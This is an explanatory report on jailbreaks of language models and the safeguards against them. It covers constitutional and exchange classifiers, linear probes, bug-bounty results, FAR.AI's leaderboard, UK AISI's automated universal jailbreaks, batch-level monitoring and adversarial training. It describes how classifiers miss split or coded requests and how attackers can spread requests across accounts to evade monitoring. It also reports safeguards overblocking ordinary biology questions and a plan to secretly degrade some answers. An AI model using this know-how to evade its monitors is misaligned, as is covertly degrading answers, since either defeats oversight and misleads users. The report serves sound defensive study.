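Small models whose internal activity anyone can inspect allow a more direct test. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) applied 35 published jailbreak methods to 300 harmful requests and ran the resulting prompts on five such models. (The paper reports 10,800 attempts, although 35 times 300 is 10,500.) An automatic grader marked which attempts succeeded. The researchers then trained detectors to predict success from the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer.

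When the training data included examples of every method, the detectors were right more than 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% on the other two. Guessing would score 50%. New detectors were then trained on nine of the ten most successful methods at a time and tested on the one left out. Their average accuracy was typically below 70%, and they often did worse than guessing. The exception was a Mistral model that, according to the paper, had no safety fine-tuning, and whose detectors did consistently better on the omitted methods.

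Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreak methods exploit different features of a prompt, rather than one weakness common to all jailbreaks. Their result also makes it harder to use Wei and colleagues' two causes as classes. If each of the ten methods worked because of one of those causes, at least nine would share a cause with another method, yet detectors trained on nine methods mostly failed to recognise the tenth.

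Jailbreaks could still have shared causes despite this. A detector may learn superficial features of the methods it sees. Two jailbreaks could also succeed because of the same gap in training but produce different patterns inside the model. Some of the data were thin, since on one of the Llama models the best method worked on 14% of requests, or about 42 of the 300. The models were also far smaller than commercial ones.

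The detectors had at least found something that affects behaviour. When the researchers shifted a model's internal activity in the direction that the detectors used as a sign of a successful jailbreak, harmful answers nearly doubled. Shifting it the other way reduced them about as much as further safety training did.

Peng and colleagues got better transfer in RapidResponseBench, where a classifier retrained on one example of each strategy also stopped most variants of those strategies. The two studies used different models and detectors, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Together they still suggest that variants of one strategy belong in the same class, while different strategies may not.

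### Same meaning, different form

Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, studied only one kind of safeguard failure, in which a model treats two inputs differently although they mean the same thing. They compared requests in a single message with equivalent requests spread over several, made similar comparisons for images and translations, and found that the safety of the models' responses varied with the structure of the input.

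Their defence rewrites an input into a form that is easier to judge before deciding whether to refuse it. They report that it made models refuse significantly more harmful inputs without refusing too many harmless ones. The defence resembles a root-cause fix because it removes the difference that the attacker relies on and does not need a list of known attacks. However, if the rewriting loses the harmful meaning, the check that follows cannot detect it.

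Broomfield and colleagues' results fit the second of Wei and colleagues' causes, because a model can understand a request in several forms but have learned to refuse it in only some of them. Broomfield and colleagues present their problem as an intermediate step, more tractable than defending against every jailbreak.

### "Universal" and "class" measure different things

A class of jailbreak is a set of strategies that work for the same reason, whereas a universal jailbreak is one strategy that unlocks many requests. The terms are easy to confuse because people also use "class" to group harms. Anthropic, for example, describes a universal jailbreak as a prompt that unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours.

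Suppose attackers know five strategies, which work for two different reasons, X and Y. A developer wants the model to refuse five requests:

| Strategy | Cause | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 | Request 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | works | works | works | works | works |
| B | X | works | works | – | – | – |
| C | X | – | – | – | works | – |
| D | Y | works | works | works | works | works |
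| E | Y | – | – | works | – | works |

A and D are universal, so if the developer blocks both, no known universal jailbreak remains. But B and C still work because of X, and E because of Y, so the developer has closed neither class. An attacker who knows all three can still get an answer to every request by using B for the first two, C for the fourth and E for the others.

Suppose the developer instead removes cause X. A, B and C stop working, and so does any future strategy that relies on X, but D still unlocks everything. Closing a class can therefore leave the model just as exposed to a single skilled attacker, at least until someone also blocks D.

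Wei and colleagues' results follow the same pattern as the example of the attacker who combines B, C and E. No single method worked on all 32 requests, but at least one method worked on each. Blocking universal jailbreaks still helps, because the attacker has to find several strategies and learn which one suits each request. For a novice who needs help with many steps, this would be much harder than reusing one prompt.

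FAR.AI's tests show that we can learn little about classes of jailbreak by counting universal jailbreaks. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how testers built attacks by combining techniques from a list of more than 60 published ones. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on over three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. On each of four models, they tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones. They found 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The 448 are different combinations of techniques from the same list, so they could have far fewer causes.

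The two models that held up may still have many narrow weaknesses. FAR.AI used only published techniques and described its standard as a minimum. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published in June 2026, claims that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks, and expects someone to find universal ones eventually. Anthropic was arguing against the suspension of its own product, and this claim helped its case, but the company was also admitting that Fable 5 had such weaknesses.

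### Grouping by harm

For deciding how urgently to respond, the harm matters more than the cause. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. It is a draft for comment, open until 21 December, and covers only jailbreaks that help with cyber-attacks. It gives each jailbreak a score from 0 to 3 on four components, which Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes as follows:

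| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Offers nothing beyond existing models and tools | The model performs about as well as it would without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and cannot be adapted | Works, without redesign, across at least two unrelated kinds of cyber-attack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
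| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain has the most weight and limits how high or low the rating can go.

The scope score measures how widely one strategy works, so it summarises one row of the grid. It is a rougher measure than FAR.AI's, because a jailbreak could score 3 by working on two unrelated kinds of attack and failing on all the others. None of the four components records whether other strategies work for the same reason. If strategies B and C were reported separately, each might get a low scope score, and the developer could not tell from the scores that one repair could fix both.

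The severity scale that Anthropic drafted with its partners has much the same components, with "universality" as its version of scope. It comes closer to accounting for cause in one respect, because Anthropic can raise a jailbreak's severity if the jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability of the model that would take a long time to patch.

Anthropic's draft also shows why harm is an unstable basis for a class. It describes a hypothetical jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a real and serious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same behaviour would score zero. The Forum's baseline moves in the same way. This makes sense for a severity rating, which should reflect what an attacker gains. But an SQL injection flaw stays in its class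 even if nobody has any reason to exploit it.

### Grouping by the part that failed

Companies usually protect a model with several safeguards, so another option is to ask which one let the attack through. Xu, Hu and colleagues list five places for a defence:

- a check on the user's input
- safety instructions that the developer adds to every conversation
- the model's own training
- monitoring while the model writes
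- a check on the finished answer

This grouping tells a developer where to make the repair. It can also settle whether something was a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with a prompt shortly after its release, and that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* explains that even if a prompt gets the model to stop refusing, a separate classifier may still block the dangerous answer.

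Jailbreaks in the same group can succeed for different reasons, though. Two jailbreaks may both get past the input check, one because the classifier never received part of the text and the other because it processed all of the text but misjudged it. The first is an ordinary software bug that can be fixed like any other, while the second may have no exact fix.

### Which groups can anyone define exactly?

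The first part of the test for class elimination is whether someone can define the forbidden behaviour exactly. Some jailbreak techniques meet this standard, because a program can look for a particular string or format. But a rule against that string or format may also block harmless users who need it, much as the quotation-mark filter did. Claude v1.3 made this kind of mistake when it refused harmless role-play.

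Wei and colleagues' causes do not pass this test. They explain how training goes wrong, but no procedure takes a prompt and identifies which cause applies to it. Su and Wassermann could write a checker for SQL injection because the cause of an injection is visible in the query's structure. Kirch and colleagues' detectors are perhaps the closest equivalent for jailbreaks, but they did poorly on methods they were not trained on.

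Developers want to forbid harm, but most definitions of harm depend on facts outside the conversation. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign. For one of the middle categories, which includes testing a company's defences by breaking in, it says legitimate cases differ from harmful ones in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. The text of a request may not reveal either. Anthropic also aims to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot. Whether an answer breaks that rule depends on what competitors have released, and nobody can be sure how hard a flaw was to find until someone has found it.

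Grouping jailbreaks by the part of the system that failed does produce some exact rules. One is that no answer reaches the user until the classifier has examined it together with the whole conversation. Ordinary code can enforce this rule for every future input. It would block attacks that rely on the classifier examining only part of an exchange, a weakness in Anthropic's early Constitutional Classifiers, but not jailbreaks that the classifier examines in full and wrongly allows.

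Broomfield and colleagues' idea offers another partial route, because a developer can require a model that refuses a request to refuse any input with the same meaning, without having to define harm. For some changes of form, a program can apply this rule exactly. If a message arrives in several parts, a program can join them and recover the original text, so a safeguard that always judges the joined version prevents anyone from evading it by splitting a message. Each further change of form needs its own rule. For many, such as translation and paraphrase, no program can decide with certainty whether the meaning is the same, so a safeguard has to rely on another model's judgement.

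## Can classifiers shut out a class of jailbreaks?

No program can decide with certainty whether two requests mean the same thing, so developers train classifiers to judge this. This should be easiest when they want to forbid only one narrow kind of harm. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, tested this by trying to stop a language model from helping anyone make a bomb. Safety training, adversarial training (in which a model practises on attacks against it) and classifiers on the input and output were all inadequate. The researchers then built a classifier that read the conversation transcript. It did better in some respects but still failed, and they concluded that jailbreak defence was unsolved even in a narrow domain.

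Three members of that team, Mrinank Sharma, Jesse Mu and Ethan Perez, also worked on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which the company described in January 2025. The new project covered more kinds of harm, from chemical to nuclear weapons, but it had the more modest goal of stopping universal jailbreaks rather than every narrow one.

### How Anthropic trained the classifiers

Anthropic generates its training examples from the constitution. The model that writes them was not trained to refuse, and another model removes any refusals. Each example comes from a known category, so nobody has to label it by hand, and it keeps its label when it is translated, paraphrased or disguised.

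The developers also have a model write new attacks based on descriptions of known jailbreak techniques. They add harmless material from contractors so that the classifiers learn what ordinary use looks like. Sharma and colleagues found that the classifiers generally improved with size, the amount of training data and the number of disguises. To forbid something new, developers can rewrite the constitution and generate another training set.

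The input classifier reads everything the user sends and can block it before the model answers. Anthropic also trained it to block attempts to set up a code with the model, because the output classifier reads the answer without the question and might miss harmful content in a coded reply.

The output classifier updates its estimate of harm after every token, and the system acts on the highest estimate so far. With invented numbers and a threshold of 0.6, it would work like this:

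| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate after this token | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Highest estimate so far | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.71 |

The system stops at the fifth token, but the user has already read the first four. Sharma and colleagues therefore wanted to train the classifier on the highest estimate. Doing so from the start made training unstable, so they first trained each estimate separately and gradually shifted towards the highest one.

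To measure each part's contribution, researchers replayed a sample of real attack attempts against different versions of the system. Only about 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training, probably because many attackers had altered their questions so much that even a fully cooperative model gave no harmful answer. Refusal training reduced the rate to about 14%, adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%.

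### The bug bounty and the public demonstration

Anthropic also paid people to attack a prototype. It invited 405 of the 800 applicants to a bug bounty on HackerOne, and about 183 actively took part. They had to get the prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for up to $15,000 per report. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They calibrated the estimate against the hours that participants reported, which may make it too high.

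Participants sent in 113 reports. None answered all ten questions, even though an answer counted if it scored half as many points for harmful detail as an unrestricted model's answer. Nine reports answered more than six questions by that standard. When answers had to match the unrestricted model's level of detail, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports.

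Some of those answers were probably less useful than their scores suggest. The automatic grader gave points for each expected detail, so a long, rambling answer could score well. A real attacker would also need help with many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrated this by assuming that the best participant had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. With ten independent steps, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them would be about 0.6% (0.6^10). But real steps are not independent, and an attacker can try again.

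One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but the cause was an error in the surrounding software that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. A developer can fix that kind of flaw exactly, like any other software bug.

The prototype was far too strict for everyday use, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. Anthropic's better-known figure, a 0.38 percentage-point increase in refusals, is for a later version trained on a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. With the prototype's broader constitution, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic. The bounty hunters had not attacked the improved version, so their 4,720 hours of testing are little evidence of how well it would resist attack.

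*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a 2026 post by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that people found one fully successful attack on Constitutional Classifiers in over 3,700 hours of red-teaming. These figures don't match those from the bounty, and seem to describe the public demonstration that Anthropic opened to all comers in early 2025. Chance could easily explain why one test had no successes and the other had one, but a single success is enough to show that the system had a universal jailbreak.

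### Judging the answer together with the question

In further testing, Anthropic found two general weaknesses. The classifiers missed some harmful requests whose parts were scattered through a longer text, and some harmful answers that looked harmless without the question. Both weaknesses arose because neither classifier read the question and the answer together.

In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier instead of retraining both on examples of these attacks. It reads the user's message first and then follows the answer as the model writes it, with the whole conversation available. They used an ordinary input classifier with no special training, so the gain did not depend on showing it examples of the new attacks. The gain may have come partly from size, though, because the model checking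 the answers was larger than the old output classifier, and larger classifiers tend to perform better anyway. The larger model also increased the computation used by the safeguards by about half.

This is the closest thing to a class-level repair in any published classifier. It removes the condition that both kinds of attack relied on, for future versions as well as existing ones. Unlike a database that receives a parameterised query, the exchange classifier still has to interpret the attacker's text and can get it wrong.

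Cunningham and colleagues then reduced the computation needed in two steps. First, they added a smaller classifier that checked every exchange and passed about 10% of them to the larger one. The small classifier could be over-cautious because it sent suspicious exchanges for a second look instead of refusing them.

They then replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, a detector that reuses numbers the main model has already calculated while writing. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

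```
score = w1 × a1 + w2 × a2 + ... + b
```

The *a* values describe the model's internal activity, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. During training, the researchers averaged the score over 16 tokens at a time so that one odd word would not raise an alarm. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines both scores to make its decision. The probe and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they caught more attacks than either alone.

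Bug-bounty participants attacked each version. Cunningham and colleagues counted a flaw as serious if a single attack got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers. The table shows Poisson intervals calculated from their counts.

| System | Serious flaws | Attempts | Flaws per 1,000 attempts (95% interval) | Real traffic refused | Computing cost |
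|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 (0.010 to 0.032) | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 (0.001 to 0.032) | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 (0.003 to 0.021) | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then separate classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 (0.0001 to 0.028) | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The classifiers clearly need much less compute than before. Refusals fell by less than Anthropic's summary implies, because it compares the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper. Anthropic's own version of the older design refused 0.073%, and the final system refused slightly more than the two before it.

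The security figures are much less certain. The interval for the last system runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 flaws per thousand attempts, which includes the first system's rate of 0.0187. If the last system had been no better than the first, testers would have expected to find 3.7 flaws in 198,000 attempts, and the chance of finding one or none would have been

```
e^(-3.7) × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 0.12
```

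This rises to about 15% after also allowing for uncertainty in the first system's rate, so these counts alone aren't enough to show that the last system is harder to break than the first.

There is better evidence for judging the whole exchange, which all three later systems do. Together they had 8 serious flaws in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. If the true rate had stayed the same, the later systems would have done at least this well only about 4.5% of the time. The change probably helped, and may have cut the rate by a little more than half.

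The tests differed, though. For the last two systems Anthropic gave participants sample questions and scoring guides, raised the top reward to $35,000 and replaced four of the eight questions. Most of these changes should have helped the attackers. A rate per attempt also gives a beginner's careless try the same weight as an expert's careful one. Time spent is another useful measure, although participants reported it themselves. Four jailbreaks answered all eight questions on the oldest system and took 27 hours each on average, while the only one for the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

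Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the third system, but a footnote in Cunningham and colleagues' paper reports that expert red-teamers outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort. Nobody found one for the last system in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, but more determined attackers might, as they did with the third.

### Monitoring across many requests

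In February 2026 UK AISI reported that an automated attack had produced universal jailbreaks against both Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5, using several hundred thousand requests in each case. The institute thinks improving the classifiers may not be enough to stop such attacks. It recommends batch-level monitoring, in which a company looks for suspicious patterns across many requests as well as judging each one separately.

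Reviewing accounts that trigger many flags can expose a search for jailbreaks without a better classifier. Suppose a company's classifier flags 0.05% of harmless requests, and an ordinary customer sends 2,000 requests a month. That customer will trigger one flag a month on average. If flags are independent, the chance of ten or more in a month is about one in nine million. Suppose someone else uses 660,000 requests to search for a jailbreak, roughly the number that AISI used against Constitutional Classifiers. If the classifier flags only 1% of them, the search triggers 6,600 flags. A company that reviews every account with ten flags would notice the search long before it finished.

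Flags aren't independent in practice. A toxicologist who triggers one is likely to trigger more, so the company needs a person or a second system to review each case before banning anybody. Attackers can also spread requests over many accounts, which the company then has to link. Monitoring does nothing to stop someone who arrives with a jailbreak that already works and needs only a few dozen answers. It mainly makes jailbreaks harder to find, as an exploit mitigation makes exploits harder to develop.

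AISI's experience partly supports the idea. Its researchers worked on accounts that OpenAI had exempted from bans, and they expect repeated flags would probably have led to a ban on an ordinary account. Both companies have since added countermeasures aimed at this particular attack.

OpenAI already uses some monitoring of this kind. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), automated systems look across conversations for unsafe patterns that no single moment would reveal. When an account crosses a set threshold, OpenAI may watch it more closely, block more of its requests, or suspend it. Businesses that serve many people through one account can attach an identifier to each person's requests, so OpenAI can act against one user without cutting off the rest. The company calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" because researchers who defend systems can look much like attackers.

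### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Companies test their safeguards in different ways and at different times, which makes the results hard to compare. A report by the research group GovAI, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models. FAR.AI's leaderboard is an attempt to provide such a method. Two companies' models on it had hundreds of universal jailbreaks, while two others' had none.

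For their technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. They expected exact copies of public prompts to work badly because companies block prompts that circulate widely. So they usually kept the idea behind a technique and rewrote the text. This resembles how attackers return to software flaws after an incomplete patch.

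| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 combinations chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with about 6% of the random ones. But the expert mostly succeeded in the same areas as the random search, which suggests that a cheap automated search is a good way for a company to find the weakest points in its defences.

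The two zeros show that safeguards can stop a broad range of known attacks, even in combinations the developers may never have seen, but they don't show that every such combination fails. The toolkit can produce more than 100 million valid combinations. If one in 10,000 worked, there would be about 10,000 jailbreaks, and a random sample of 1,000 combinations would still miss them all 90% of the time. The $14,000 is a lower bound on the cost of a search that never succeeded, and it applies only to people who use this method.

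The counts for the weaker models are probably too low. When members of the team checked 600 answers by hand, they found that the automatic graders had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks but counted only 2.3% of the failures as successes.

Grok's results also show how a developer can close off one domain and leave others open. An expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in the older Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the expert found at least about as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3. The change helps protect against biological weapons, but it does not remove the reasons the jailbreaks worked.

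Timm and colleagues turned the test into a proposed rule, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if no known or easily discovered example of the listed attacks can reliably get practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyber-attacks. To meet it, they recommend several independent layers of defence, including separate checks on the user's input, the model's reasoning, its internal activity and its answer. They also advise companies to test combinations of attacks. Failing the standard means that someone can break the model with techniques that other companies already block, but meeting it does not certify the model as secure.

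*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, claims that every weakness the testers found belongs to a known class of attack that already has a defence. "Class" here means a family of techniques, so the claim does not imply that the defences stop every future member of each family. Still, the difference between the companies is hard to explain except by the work they have put in. Xander Davies's talk *State of Jailbreaks* reaches a similar conclusion from UK AISI's tests. The institute broke every system it tried, but the time it needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance, which suggests that models do not become safer simply by becoming more intelligent.

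The results also seem to have influenced the views of Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI. The introduction to his interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, says that until recently he was fairly pessimistic about whether effective defences against misuse were possible.

### Two tests of GPT-5.6 Sol

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, but UK AISI found them in the cyber domain in every round of its pre-launch testing. OpenAI reports that AISI often needed only hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific jailbreaks, but AISI expects further testing to reveal similar ones.

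The two results are compatible because the tests differed. FAR.AI prepared its attacks in advance and left out any method that adapts to the target's responses, whereas AISI could adjust its attacks after each failure. OpenAI also showed AISI the exact wording of its policy, the reasoning of the model that checks answers and the classifiers' verdicts as they happened, none of which an outside attacker would have. FAR.AI sent chat messages, with at most a scripted follow-up, while AISI also tested long tasks. FAR.AI tested the model in the week of 13 July, after OpenAI made its repairs.

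Software vendors test mitigations in much the same way, by giving skilled people inside knowledge and timing them. AISI's result is the better guide to whether the safeguards have a weakness, while FAR.AI's is the better guide to whether someone using public techniques would find it. An outsider without AISI's access would presumably need more than a few hours, but nobody has measured how much more.

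OpenAI also ran its own search for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing time on an Nvidia A100 chip. It then checked whether the best jailbreak made the model less capable, which can happen because the model has to work around its safeguards while doing the task. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another, according to Cunningham and colleagues. OpenAI found almost no such loss. With the safeguards switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it.

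Developers therefore can't rely on jailbreaks to make a model's answers worse. The safeguards did much more to limit the attack. With them switched on, the model solved 10.0% of the tasks under the same jailbreak at first, and none after OpenAI strengthened them. The drop to zero shows that the patch worked against one known attack, but it gives no estimate for other attacks. On a deliberately difficult set of test cases, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology material and 80.6% of the high-risk cybersecurity material.

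### Safety margins and their price

A developer can make a classifier harder to fool by blocking requests that look only slightly suspicious. Disguising a harmful request tends to lower the score that the classifier gives it, so a lower threshold leaves more room for error. This extra room is the safety margin. An example with invented scores shows the cost:

| Request | Score | Blocked above 0.9 | Blocked above 0.4 |
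|---|---|---|---|
| Open request for help with an attack | 0.95 | yes | yes |
| The same request in disguise | 0.55 | no | yes |
| Security worker checking her own company's systems | 0.60 | no | yes |
| Student asking how passwords work | 0.10 | no | no |

The lower threshold blocks both the disguised attack and the security worker's request. No threshold can block the attack and allow her request, because the classifier scores her request as slightly more harmful. A better classifier might tell them apart, but if the difference is who is asking, the text may not show it.

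Claude Fable 5's safeguards launched with a wide safety margin. According to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic had expected fewer than 5% of sessions to trigger them and switch to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Users soon reported many false positives. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz said that ordinary cancer terminology had set the safeguards off. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" also triggered a switch to the older model, although the same question soon worked normally. The article describes Fable 5's filters as almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model.

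The 5% of sessions and the classifier paper's 0.05% of traffic aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many requests. If a typical session had 20 requests, a 5% chance per session would correspond to about 0.26% per request, still about five times the published rate. Fable 5's safeguards also covered hacking, where harmless and harmful work overlap heavily, while the paper's classifiers covered only weapons.

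Anthropic widened the margin further when it repaired Fable 5 in June. According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, the margin now includes requests that are fairly clearly harmless. OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those of its earlier models. OpenAI admits that this gets in the way of ordinary users, and lets them retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

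Both companies also try to make false alarms less disruptive. In GPT-5.6 Sol, a detector that monitors the model's internal activity can pause an answer while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. If it is harmless, the answer resumes after a brief delay. This lets OpenAI make the first detector more sensitive without refusing everything it flags, much as Anthropic does with its two-stage system.

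Users can complain about a false positive only if they know it happened. At launch, Anthropic planned to lower the quality of Fable 5's answers, without telling users, when a request seemed aimed at developing rival AI models. Researchers objected that they could no longer trust their own measurements of the model. Understanding AI reports that within days Anthropic began openly sending those requests to Opus 4.8 instead.

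## Can training make a model resist a class of jailbreaks?

A classifier doesn't change the model behind it, so an attacker who gets past the classifier faces only the resistance the model acquired in training. Developers have tried several ways to strengthen that resistance. The longest-running work is in image recognition, where researchers have studied a simpler form of the problem since about 2013.

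### Training against the worst case

An image classifier assigns a label such as "horse" or "truck" to a picture. An attacker can change every pixel by an amount that most people would never notice and make the classifier give the wrong label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defence as a single optimisation problem:

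```
minimise over θ:   average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]
```

Here *x* is a picture, *y* its correct label and *θ* the model's parameters. The attacker's change to the picture is *δ*, and *S* is the set of changes the attacker may make. The loss *L* is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. In this method, called adversarial training, the inner part of the formula finds the most damaging permitted change to each picture, and the outer part adjusts the model until even that change does little harm.

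Suppose training could produce either of two models, with these invented losses on the same picture:

| Model | Unchanged picture | Change 1 | Change 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Ordinary training leads to A, which does better on the unchanged picture, while adversarial training leads to B, which does slightly worse on ordinary pictures but has a much milder worst case.

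If the worst-case loss were close to zero for every picture, no change in *S* could fool the model, including changes nobody has thought of. But training cannot try every change, so it searches for a harmful one, usually in ten steps. With this search, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation, and the protection is only as good as the search. Certified defences instead prove a limit on the damage, but the limits they can prove so far are much weaker.

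The standard benchmark is CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. Under the usual rule, the attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 255. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that the model still labels correctly under attack. Mądry and colleagues reached 46%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 74% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 98 models dating from 2018 to 2024 from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, and the most robust scored 75.28%.

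That model labels 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model, so it makes about thirteen times as many mistakes when nobody is attacking. Some of the difference comes from the models' designs. On average, the 98 robust models were 12.0 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model, but only 7.6 points below ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

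The leaderboard figures are more reliable than most early claims because every model faces the same set of strong attacks. Talluri (2026) reports in *Auto-ART*, a literature review by one independent researcher, that when the designers of those attacks re-tested more than 50 defended models, they measured lower accuracy than originally claimed in all but one case, often by more than ten points.

To estimate how far the method could go, Bartoldson and colleagues also trained models of many sizes on up to 100 million artificial pictures and fitted curves to the results. They predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the AI chips then in use, compared with a little over 10^21 operations for their own best model.

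In a small test, people also scored about 90% on the altered pictures. About a tenth of the alterations had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted, so no classifier should be expected to give it. The best model's 75% is therefore about 15 points below human performance, though 25 below a perfect score. The rule about pixel values is exact, but it allows some changes that should change the label.

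Nothing in the jailbreak literature defines its target as precisely as this rule does. The rule meets the class-elimination test's requirement for an exact definition, and it covers pictures nobody has taken yet. But it fails on enforcement, because the model applies the rule by interpreting the picture the attacker has altered. After more than a decade of work, about a quarter of the altered pictures still fool the best model.

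### What happens outside the trained kind of change

Attackers need not keep to small changes in every pixel. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained image classifiers against one kind of change and tested them on six others, including artificial fog, artificial snow and stretching. The scores are relative: 100 means that a model did as well as one trained specifically against that kind of change. In these results, the researchers had trained the models against small changes to every pixel:

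| Largest change in training | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Score against the trained kind | Average score against six other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Every trained model scored higher than the untrained one on the unfamiliar kinds of change, so some resistance carried over. But beyond a change size of about 4, harder training raised the score on the trained kind and lowered it on the others. A developer who tested only the trained kind would have seen progress while the model became easier to fool in other ways.

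Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, measured a sharper drop. Their CIFAR-10 model labelled 71.0% of pictures correctly when the attacker could change every pixel a little, but 16.4% when the attacker could instead make larger changes to a few pixels. The 71.0% figure is not comparable with the leaderboard's because their limit on the change to each pixel was half the usual one.

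They used a simple artificial problem to show why one kind of resistance can undermine another. Suppose a model has to guess whether a label is +1 or −1 from two sources of evidence:

- One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time.
- Each of 10,000 weak features averages 0.02 times the label, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Their sum averages 200 times the label and has the right sign about 98% of the time.

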